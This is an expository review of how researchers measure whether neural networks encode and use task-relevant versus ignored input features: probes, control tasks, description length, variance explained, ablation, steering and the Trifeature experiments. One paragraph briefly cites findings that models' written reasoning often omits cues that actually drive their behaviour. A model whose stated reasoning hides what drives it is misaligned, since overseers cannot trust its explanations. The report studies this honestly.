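# Do neural networks encode and retrieve relevant input features more strongly than ignored ones?

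## What it means for a feature to be relevant, encoded and retrieved

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the details of those operations, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Inputs usually carry far more detail than the output needs, and researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have long asked what happens to the extra detail.

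Suppose a network whose only task is to name shapes is shown a red striped triangle. Shape is relevant to this task, but colour and texture are not, because the right answer is "triangle" whatever the figure's colour or texture. We can then ask whether the network's activations still encode the red and the stripes, whether they encode them as strongly as the triangle, and whether the network or anything else can retrieve them. To find out, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built 100,000 such images, with 100 versions of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours.

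A feature is a property that can be computed from the input, such as the colour of an object in an image or its shape or texture, or the tense of a verb in a sentence. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, write it as a function f(I), which takes an input I and returns a value such as "red". People who study the insides of networks often use the word for a pattern in the network instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for a geometric structure in the network's activity, such as a direction along which the activity shifts whenever the input contains something red. Mixing the two meanings obscures how a property of the input relates to a pattern in the network, so this report calls redness in the picture a feature and the pattern that represents it in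 the network its encoding.

A feature is relevant when the correct output depends on its value. It is ignored when it is present in the input but the correct output would be the same whatever its value. A feature that is ignored in this sense can still badly impair a network's performance. It can also be correlated with the correct output. Suppose that half of the triangles in the training images are red and the rest take other colours at random, as in a set-up used by Hermann and Lampinen. The correct answer still does not depend on colour, but colour helps predict it, so a network can lower its error by using colour. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature irrelevant to a task only if it has no correlation with the label.

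### What makes a feature relevant

In the triangle example, an explicit task determines which features are relevant. Each training image has a shape label, and training pushes the weights towards outputs that match the labels. If the shape labels were replaced with colour labels and the images stayed the same, colour would become relevant and shape would be ignored. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Use and usability* with a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food, but may matter a good deal to one looking for a place to climb out.

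Many large networks are first trained without labels of this sort, on an objective whose answers come from the raw text or images themselves. A language model learns to predict the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the plural of "keys" is relevant because it decides between "are" and "is", but the singular of "cabinet" is not. Over a large body of text, almost any property of a sentence helps predict some next word, so the objective makes a great many features relevant, each only some of the time. An image network may instead learn to give two random crops of the same image similar internal descriptions, and crops of other images different ones. The triangle's red colour and stripes appear in both crops and help with the match, but its position in the frame changes from crop to crop and does not help. If the designers also shift the colours of each crop at random, colour stops being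 a reliable clue too.

A prompt can determine which features are relevant even after training, when the weights no longer change. If a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) is shown the triangle and asked "What colour is it?", colour is relevant, but if it is asked for the shape, colour is ignored. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) reports a very similar comparison, in which an instruction to focus on either shape or colour came before the same pictures of coloured shapes. Compared with a neutral description of the scene, the shape instruction moved the model's encoding of each object further in the direction typical of its shape, and the colour instruction moved it further in the direction typical of its colour.

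These sources of relevance can conflict for the same feature. Suppose a vision-language model is shown a red object and asked "What shape is it?" The model was trained on captions that often name colours, so red is irrelevant to the prompt but relevant to the training objective. A researcher who finds red encoded in the model may call it waste or sound preparation, depending on which source of relevance she has in mind. The claim that a network keeps "irrelevant" information therefore means little unless it specifies what the information is irrelevant to.

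### Where a network holds a feature

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, typically applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The list of numbers at a given layer is the hidden state. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In a shape classifier, the final layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible shape. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the shape with the highest probability is the answer. Red can influence the answer only through the logits.

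Most language models and vision-language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or small patches of an image) and has a separate hidden state for each token position at each layer. Its layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + output of attention + output of the feed-forward block

The feed-forward block works on each position separately, while attention connects positions. Barez and colleagues write the state at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. This running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that, as a result, what a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it, which bears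 directly on what happens to the colour. They also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it from the stream and writing its negative.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head at a given position assigns weights to the positions it can read from, takes the weighted average of their contents, and adds the result to its own position's stream. In the usual text-generating model, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, note that most current vision-language models place the image before the question. In these models, the hidden states at the image positions cannot depend on the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) demonstrates this on a single picture. The concepts read from the image positions are bit-for-bit identical under two different questions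 when the image comes first, but they differ when the question comes first. Song and colleagues could find an effect of the prompt at the image positions because they put the prompt before the image.

The model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last position, which yields one logit for every token in the vocabulary. For the model to answer "red", information about the colour has to reach that position, and attention carries it there from the image patches. Retrieval means that the model itself recovers a feature to produce an output. It may recover the feature from its hidden states, from earlier text, or from its weights, as when it completes a sentence about the colour of fire engines without being given an image.

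A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a single hidden state forward. It computes each new state from the previous one and the next element, and it cannot look back at earlier positions. If an early element matters twenty steps later, some trace of it must have survived twenty updates to the hidden state. Barez and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Elman was already tracking such states word by word through sentences in 1991.

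### Four claims about an ignored colour

The claim that the shape network "still represents" red could mean that a researcher can decode the colour from the hidden states, that colour explains much of the variance in those states, that colour affects the answer, or that the network can report the colour. Each of these can be true without the next one being true.

To decode the colour, a researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states for many images and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the colour from them. If the probe succeeds on new images, the hidden states contain the colour information in a form the probe can use. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but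 a simple linear readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed it further.

A feature can be perfectly decodable and still explain very little of the variance in the hidden state. If a hidden state consisted of a thousand numbers that varied equally and independently across images, and one of them tracked colour exactly, a probe would get the colour right every time, but colour would explain only a thousandth of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found a real case in a small network they trained to output two properties of a string of 32 binary digits: an easy one (the value of a particular digit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other digits is odd). The network was perfectly accurate on both with new inputs, yet the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Along the two main directions of variation, the hidden states formed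 two clusters that followed the easy property and showed hardly any sign of the hard one. The hard property's small share was still enough to determine an output, so a low share of variance doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

A large share also doesn't mean that colour affects the answer. The shape network's logits are weighted sums of its last hidden state. If a change from red to blue moves that state a long way but raises every shape's logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Whether the network uses the colour is a causal question, and the direct test is to change red to blue inside the network, leave the rest alone, and see whether the answer changes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the gap between what a system represents and what it uses as a recurring pitfall in research on both brains and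 networks. They note that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise. Intervention can make a feature look less important than it is, because when researchers switch off attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss.

Most of the evidence on this gap concerns decodability more than variance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another encode linguistic properties the task does not require. In synthetic tests, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were distributed through the data as random noise. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) asked vision-language models to say in one word whether an image contained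 a certain object. No question asked for the number of other objects in the scene, but a linear probe on the best layer of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could estimate it with an average error of 0.60, against 2.00 for the baseline. The error was 1.78 when the number was estimated from the two logits for "yes" and "no", so the scores that decided the reply retained little information about it.

Relevant features can also go unused. In an example from Veikherman and colleagues, a model shown a picture of a red traffic light answers "green". For questions about the colour, material and shape of objects, they estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present inside one model in 84.4% of its errors, and inside another in 70.0%. These estimates rely on probes, which can be wrong; the conservative lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%.

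Whether a network can report a feature is a separate question from whether the feature affects its output. The shape network only outputs shapes, so it can't report "red" even if red sways it towards "triangle". A vision-language model can name colours, and may well give the right one when a user asks, even if the colour had no effect on its earlier answer about the shape. Red could also affect the model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites findings that models' written reasoning often omits cues that drive their behaviour, and that vision-language models mention cues from images even less often than cues from text. Barez and colleagues review whether language models have access to their own internal states, and judge that they can have it for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

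### Discard it or leave it alone

The information bottleneck principle suggests that a well-trained shape network discards colour. As Baker and colleagues summarise it, the best hidden state for a task is sufficient, meaning it contains as much task-relevant information as the input does, and minimal, meaning it contains nothing else. For the red triangle, that would mean encoding "triangle" and no colour. There are also practical reasons to expect this. Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that a decision that relies on irrelevant information may fail on new inputs. A network also has limited room to represent information. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single feed-forward layer in a transformer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all the layers have to share that stream.

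The opposite expectation is that networks keep encoding features they ignore, because training rewards only right answers. Once red no longer interferes with the choice of shape, removing it brings little further gain. A transformer would also have to learn to remove it, because the residual stream carries everything forward by default. Fedzechkina and colleagues list this among the reasons compression may fail. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that fine detail of the input remains recoverable across broad regions of feature space in both vision and language models, and presents this as evidence against the assumption that abstraction must discard detail.

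Hermann and Lampinen found the earlier literature divided. Some theorists held that deep networks discard information that a task does not need, and others disputed how general this was. Several groups had decoded features unrelated to an image's category from networks trained to classify images. But networks that learn a new task often lose the ability to do an old one, so training must alter or suppress at least some of what the network had encoded.

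The two expectations can be tested by comparing how accurately a probe reads colour from a network's hidden states before and after training. A probe can read some features even when the network's weights are random. Accuracy should fall below this untrained baseline towards chance if training discards colour, and stay close to the baseline if training leaves colour alone. The argument for discarding also assumes a fixed target, such as shape for a shape classifier. A general-purpose model may have to name the triangle's shape now and its colour in the next message. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that it is unclear what such a model could safely discard, since nobody knows its targets in advance.

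## Measuring how strongly a feature is encoded

To find out whether a shape classifier still encodes colour, a researcher must choose a set of images, a layer, a probe and a baseline for the probe's accuracy. A bad choice of any of these can give a convincing but wrong answer, and even careful probing does not show whether the network uses colour.

### From images to a decoding score

Hermann and Lampinen trained two widely used image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name the shape, texture or colour of the object in each picture. Their training sets had 3,430 images, in which the three features were uncorrelated. They tested each network on images whose ignored features had values absent from its training set. For example, a network trained to name colours might be tested on squares, triangles and circles after training only on other shapes.

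They then recorded the hidden states at several upper layers and, for each layer and each feature, trained a probe with a single linear step:

p = softmax(Wh + c)

Here h is the hidden state, W and c are the numbers the probe learns, and p contains one probability for each possible value of the feature.

A probe also needs test stimuli that differ from its training stimuli, or it can score well by memorising the training set. With language, using different sentences for training and testing may not be enough, because the same words can appear in both sets. Ravichander and colleagues also used different label-carrying words in each set, so a probe for tense could not succeed by remembering that "walked" is a past form.

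The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance, which is 14.3% with seven possible colours. But probes often beat chance by a wide margin even on a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen also used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another, treating the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. From the last convolutional stage of an untrained AlexNet, their probes identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. A random network's hidden state is still a function of the pixels, so it retains much of the information in the picture. It retains colour best, since any single pixel of the object determines it, and the probes read colour perfectly from the same stage.

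A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with its accuracy on an untrained network. Suppose a probe reads colour from a shape-trained network with 80% accuracy. If the untrained baseline is 100%, training removed some of the colour information. Comparing the 80% only with chance would wrongly suggest that the network had learned to encode colour, which it doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen call a rise above the untrained baseline enhancement and a fall below it suppression. The baseline has to come from the same architecture and layer because it varies with both. For the letters, it was only about 25% in ResNet-50, and in AlexNet it fell through the later layers. Where the baseline is already 100%, accuracy can't show any enhancement.

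Language models complicate this comparison because researchers often randomise only part of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the first recurrent layer and 96.6% on the second. When they put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3%. The word vectors were still trained, so comparing against this baseline isolates what the recurrent layers learned from context and shows little about what ELMo as a whole learned.

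### How much of the hidden state a feature takes up

A probe predicts the feature from the hidden state. To measure encoding strength, Lampinen and colleagues run the regression the other way and predict the hidden state from the feature:

R² = 1 − E‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

In this formula, φ(I) is the hidden state for input I minus the average hidden state, f(I) is the value of the feature, W is the best linear map from f(I) to φ(I), and E is the average over inputs. The denominator is the total variance of the hidden states, and the numerator is the variance that remains after using W to predict them from the feature. They fit W on one set of inputs and compute R² on another, so R² can be negative when W fits the second set poorly.

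A hidden state h = (2a, 0.2b) encodes two independent features, a and b, which each equal +1 or −1 equally often. The sign of the first number gives a and the sign of the second gives b, so a linear probe decodes both perfectly. The first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.04, so a explains 99% of the total variance and b explains 1%.

The difference matters once there is noise. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to both numbers, the sign of the first still gives the value of a almost every time, while the sign of the second gives the value of b only about 84% of the time. But a later layer could multiply the second number by ten, which would give the two features equal shares without adding any information about b, so encoding strength describes only one layer at its own scale. The shares also add up properly only when the features are independent,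 because the regression counts the variance that correlated features have in common toward both.

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between hidden states. Neuroscientists use it to compare a brain with a network, whose activity values they can't match one to one. For each system, they compute the distance between its responses to every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists. To examine a single feature, researchers can correlate the network's distances with an ideal list, in which the distance is 1 for pairs that differ in the feature and 0 for pairs that share it.

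For the hidden state above, two inputs that differ only in a are 4 apart, and two that differ only in b are 0.4 apart. Over the four possible inputs, the correlation is above 0.999 with the ideal list for a and about −0.50 with the ideal list for b. A network that does not encode b at all would have practically the same score for b. Similarity analysis can therefore miss a feature that a probe decodes perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues found the same distortion in trained networks, some of which appeared more similar to networks computing different features than to networks computing the same features.

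A researcher can also measure where a single input lies along a concept direction. The usual way to find a direction for red is to subtract the average hidden state of blue objects from that of red objects. Projecting a new hidden state onto that direction gives one number, which makes it easy to compare the same picture under two prompts, as Song and colleagues did with their shape and colour instructions. However, the direction also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups. For example, if b agreed with a in 75% of inputs, the difference of averages for b would be (2, 0.4), which points mostly along a.

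### What a probe can learn on its own

A probe is a trained model, and a powerful one may learn the labels with little help from any structure in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. In their control for part-of-speech tagging, every distinct word receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

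On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Dropout, the most common method of constraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

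Two layers can also rank in the opposite order when compared by selectivity instead of accuracy. ELMo's second recurrent layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe there may rely more on recognising words and less on an encoding of their grammatical role.

This explanation also points to a problem with control tasks. The random tags depend on word identity, which the hidden states encode, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when probing a model through prompts. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

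A control is informative only if it tests for the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

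Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that two people have the same hidden states but only one has the labels, and she must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger batches until all the labels have been sent. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits: one bit if p is 0.5, but only about 0.0145 if p is 0.99. The total is

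L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | their hidden states)

where K is the number of possible labels, t is the number of labels in the first batch, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. A feature with a clear encoding has a short code, because the probe predicts well after a few examples.

Voita and Titov found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, their probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Description length also separated trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of part-of-speech experiments, a probe scored 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on a random one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length depends on the number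 of labels and examples, so it is comparable only on the same data.

Linear probes can also miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, so a nonlinear probe is a useful check when the linear one fails. In some such cases in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra. In one transformer layer, for example, it scored 0.525, while the linear probe scored 0.560. If the nonlinear probe also fails, a nonlinear encoding is less likely but still possible.

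### A property the task could not use

To show that models encode linguistic properties they do not need, Ravichander and colleagues built training sets in which one property never varied and so could not help with the task. They started with MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. They made a second set in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) and a third in which every object was singular (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size.

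The models either summed word vectors or read the sentence with a recurrent network in both directions. After training, a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units tried to recover the property from sentences in which it did vary. Chance was 50%. These are the results for the recurrent model that averaged its hidden states:

| Property | Trained where it was useless | Trained on ordinary pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
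| Tense of main verb | 82.79% | 82.93% |
| Number of subject | 78.81% | 79.53% |
| Number of object | 75.48% | 76.11% |

The gap was at most 2.7 points for every model and property, so high probing accuracy was not evidence that the property had been useful in training.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the same recurrent model was trained on the full collection starting from random word vectors, its probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, so probing results can partly reflect what a model learned before the task. Even so, models that started from random word vectors encoded each property about equally well whether or not the training pairs made it useless for the task.

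The experiment has two weaknesses. The automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only 89.37% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained in the "useless" set. More importantly, training creates no pressure to suppress a property that never varies, whereas colour can interfere with the answers of a shape classifier that sees every colour. Ravichander and colleagues' synthetic test with random noise is closer to that case. The models judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the noise was a letter c that appeared at random in half of the strings. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded the c less well but did the task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason such features persist.

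### Removing and steering

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing its hidden state and observing the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from a model's hidden states and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They applied this to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to test, for example, whether it needs information about a word's part of speech to predict that word. They found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the property mattered for the task.

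For example, suppose the network's answer is the sign of the second number in the two-number hidden state. Setting that number to zero removes 1% of the variance and destroys the answer, while setting the first number to zero removes 99% of the variance and doesn't change the answer.

For a direction v, removal and several related edits have the same form:

h′ = h + (q − v·h) v / ‖v‖²

This sets the projection v·h to a chosen value q and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. Setting q = 0 removes the component along v, and setting q to another input's projection replaces the original value with that input's.

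Removing a direction can make a feature seem less important to the network than it is, or more important. If the network has a second copy of the feature elsewhere, its behaviour may not change even though it normally uses the copy that was removed. Partly for this reason, *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs a feature. If v also picks up a correlated feature, like the direction (2, 0.4) above, removing v damages both features. When Ravichander and colleagues try to suppress a property, they therefore conclude that the model didn't need the information if it still does its task without it, but they don't treat a drop in performance as proof that the model did need it.

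Steering adds a multiple of v to the hidden state. Lampinen and colleagues used it to flip a small network's answer about one feature without changing its answer about another. In a large language model, however, adding a large enough multiple may trigger computations that no ordinary input would.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this possibility by auditing published results. One of these results concerned a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A latent is a direction extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break hidden states down into a few active components. This latent tends to be active when the model reads the name of a person, film or place it knows little about. Che and Li confirmed that steering with it works. On 400 questions about unfamiliar entities, steering raised the share that the model declined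 to answer from 33.0% to 79.0%.

They then set the latent to a high value that still occurs on ordinary inputs, near the 95th percentile. Refusals to answer rose by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). At the value the published steering reaches, which is beyond any they observed without editing, refusals rose by 12.0 points. The fair comparison for the 1.5 is this 12.0 rather than the original steering's 46, because these later edits changed only one token, while the original steering changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt. Even on this comparison, most of the effect arises outside the natural range.

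Che and Li separate four claims that researchers often conflate: that a direction tracks a concept, that pushing along it controls a behaviour, that its natural values suffice to produce the behaviour, and that the model uses it. To test the last two, they pair an input that shows the behaviour with a matched input that does not. Installation copies the direction's value from the first input to the second, and removal copies the second input's value to the first. They express both effects as fractions of the natural difference in behaviour between the two inputs. In a rescue test, they disturb an earlier layer, restore the direction's natural value at a later one, and measure the fraction of the disturbance's effect on behaviour that this undoes.

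| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directions for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The agreement directions, which help a model choose "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses", pass every test. The Llama direction is harder to interpret because its natural value is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, yet removing it has little effect. Che and Li point out that later components may have compensated for the removal, as they do when researchers switch off attention heads, so the removal score of 0.07 may be too low. Low scores on installation, removal and rescue together would be better evidence that a model ignores a feature,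 though only for the layer and tokens the researchers edited.

### Information that is both encoded and read out

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they record from an animal that must tell two stimuli apart. A group of neurons may carry information about the stimulus that never reaches the animal's choice. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define intersection information as the part of the encoded stimulus information that also informs the choice. With S for the stimulus, R for the neural response and C for the choice, it is

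I(S; R; C) = min{SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C})}

SI(C : {S; R}) is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, meaning that either alone would supply it. Intersection information should be zero when the response encodes nothing about the stimulus, but SI(C : {S; R}) can be positive even then, because S and R can share information about C while being independent of each other. Taking the smaller of the two terms guarantees a value of zero in that case. Intersection information also can't exceed the information that any two of the three variables carry about each other.

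For a network, S can be a feature such as an object's colour, R part of the hidden state, and C the answer. If the shape network's answers are statistically independent of colour, intersection information is zero, however easily a probe decodes red. It can also be zero when S, R and C are all related to one another. For example, part of the hidden state might encode shape in a way that later layers don't use, and also make the answer "triangle" more likely for reasons unrelated to shape, while the network gets its shape information from somewhere else. Separate tests would find that this part predicts both the shape and the answer, and could wrongly suggest that the answer depends on the shape information it contains.

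Pica and colleagues compute their measure from observed frequencies, without changing anything in the system. It would therefore give the same score to a signal the network uses and to an exact copy that the network never reads. Such observational evidence may be the best available in animals, where interventions are difficult, but in an artificial network a researcher can edit the copy to test whether the network uses it.

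### Comparing a relevant feature with an ignored one

The cleanest way to test whether relevance strengthens an encoding is to measure the same feature when it is relevant and when it is not. The researcher trains one network to classify colour and another to classify shape, using the same images and initial weights, then measures how strongly each encodes colour. The difference between them is due to the task. Comparing both with the untrained network shows whether training strengthened the encoding of colour in the colour network, weakened it in the shape network, or both. Comparing colour with shape within one network isn't enough, because one feature may be easier to decode from the start. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was easier to decode than shape even before training.

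When the relevant and ignored features have to be different, as in a comparison within a single network, they should be equally hard to compute and have the same number of possible values and the same frequency in the data. Lampinen and colleagues found that each of these properties can change a feature's share of the variance, even when every feature is relevant. Two digits of a random binary string, one that determines the label and one that doesn't, meet these conditions far better than colour and shape.

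The probes must also match in capacity, number of training examples and layer. If accuracy is near 100% in both networks, description length or variance explained may still reveal a difference. The causal test should swap red for blue inside both networks, using activations that occur on natural inputs. If a probe reads colour equally well in both but the swap changes only the colour network's answers, the task has changed how the network uses colour but not how well a probe can decode it.

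## What training on one task does to relevant and irrelevant features

A network could learn to classify shapes by encoding shape more strongly, encoding colour and texture less strongly, or both. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen compared trained and untrained networks to distinguish these possibilities, using images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently.

### Images in which one feature sets the label

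Hermann and Lampinen called their coloured shapes the Trifeature dataset. A program drew each shape inside a square of 128 by 128 pixels, tilted it by up to 45 degrees and put it at a random place in a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. It then added a texture, tilted independently, and a colour. The training set used seven of the ten values of each feature, which makes 343 combinations, and its 3,430 images are enough for ten images of each.

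The other dataset consists of large letters made of small ones, like the figures the psychologist David Navon studied in 1977. It pairs each large letter with small copies of every other letter, drawn at five positions, for a total of 3,250 images. Training used 23 of the 26 letters as classes.

AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. Their early layers slide small filters across the image and so roughly preserve where things are. In AlexNet, fully connected layers then combine information from all locations, while ResNet-50 averages each filter's output over the whole image just before its final layer. Hermann and Lampinen probed AlexNet at the end of its last convolutional stage and after each of the next two fully connected layers, and ResNet-50 immediately before and after the averaging. They also shrank AlexNet's two fully connected layers in proportion to the number of classes,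 from the usual 4,096 units to 95 for the letters and 29 for the coloured shapes.

### Relevant features rise and ignored ones fall

Even before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode in both architectures, followed by shape and then texture. In AlexNet, decoding accuracy fell across the fully connected layers but stayed above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen found that training made the relevant feature, which determined the label, easier to decode than in the untrained network wherever it had room to improve. It was highly decodable at every layer they probed. Training made the ignored features harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, the ignored features were easiest to decode at the last convolutional stage and became harder to decode at each later layer, the same decline as before training. The relevant feature's advantage was therefore clearest near the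 output.

The networks enhanced the relevant feature and partly suppressed the others. The balance between the two effects depends on the feature. Colour had no room to improve at AlexNet's last convolutional stage, so a colour classifier could show a difference there only by losing information about shape and texture.

These changes went in the same direction for both architectures and both datasets, but their size is harder to interpret. The probes on trained networks received images normalised to the statistics of the training set, while those on untrained networks received unnormalised images, so training wasn't the only difference. A layer of 29 units also has little room for features the task doesn't need, and Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width for later work. Narrow layers can't fully explain the changes, because ignored features also became harder to decode in ResNet-50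 after the averaging step, where the hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The probes were also linear, so some of the drop may have occurred because colour was still encoded, but in a form they couldn't decode.

Engineers often adapt a network trained to classify photographs to another task, assuming that training has made its hidden states more useful in general. Hermann and Lampinen point out that the first task may have suppressed the features the second one needs, which could help explain why pretraining sometimes brings little benefit.

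### Networks trained on different tasks

Hermann and Lampinen also measured how similar the trained networks were, using representational similarity analysis on ten images of each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour.

Two networks trained on the same task were much more alike than two trained on different tasks. Surprisingly, a trained network resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another task. Architecture and layer had comparatively little influence.

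A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the squared distance between two hidden states is the sum of penalties for differences in shape, colour and texture, each equal to 1 in the untrained network. Training on shape raises the shape penalty to 4, and training on colour raises the colour penalty to 4. If the features are independent, with equally many and equally common values, the squared distances in either trained network have a correlation of 0.82 with those in the untrained one. The squared distances in the two trained networks have a correlation of only 0.50 with each other, because training raised a different penalty in each.

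No penalty decreased in this example, so the similarity result could reflect enhancement alone or enhancement together with suppression. The evidence for suppression has to come from the probes.

The similarity scores also depend heavily on which feature the networks were trained on. Two shape-trained networks had a similarity of 0.624 (95% interval 0.615 to 0.632), but two texture-trained networks had only 0.408 (0.394 to 0.420), which is lower than the 0.619 (0.542 to 0.702) for two networks that had learned nothing. Both texture-trained networks had learned to name textures, so a low score doesn't show that two networks encode different features.

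### Position and size in a network trained on categories

A neuroscience result published in 2016 seems to contradict suppression. Researchers recorded from the visual cortex of macaques as they viewed 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. Each object appeared at a random position, size and pose in front of a random photograph, so these properties did not reveal its category. Yet linear readouts recovered position, size and pose better from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects, than from earlier areas such as V4.

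The same group trained a network to categorise photographs and applied linear readouts to its layers. The network reproduced the pattern in the brain. Its top hidden layer gave the best readout of every property they tested, including those the categories did not depend on.

The finding in macaques also holds with a different measure. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) estimated how easily a linear readout can recover an object's size and its horizontal and vertical position, and found that this gets steadily easier from raw pixels to V4 to IT. However, it analysed recordings that earlier researchers had already decoded, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on the method without adding data from new animals.

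Part of the conflict with Hermann and Lampinen comes from using different baselines. One comparison is between layers of a trained network, and the other is between the same layer before and after training. Suppose a probe recovers position with 40% accuracy from an early layer of a trained network and 60% from a late one, but recovered it with 75% accuracy from that late layer before training. Position is then easier to decode in the late layer than in the early one, even though training has suppressed it in the late layer.

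But the baseline doesn't explain everything. Within the trained AlexNet, ignored features became harder to decode from one layer to the next, whereas in the categorisation network they became easier. Hermann and Lampinen probed only upper layers, so they could have missed an increase in decodability in the lower ones. AlexNet's fully connected layers also lose information about every feature when their weights are random, so some of the decline has little to do with relevance.

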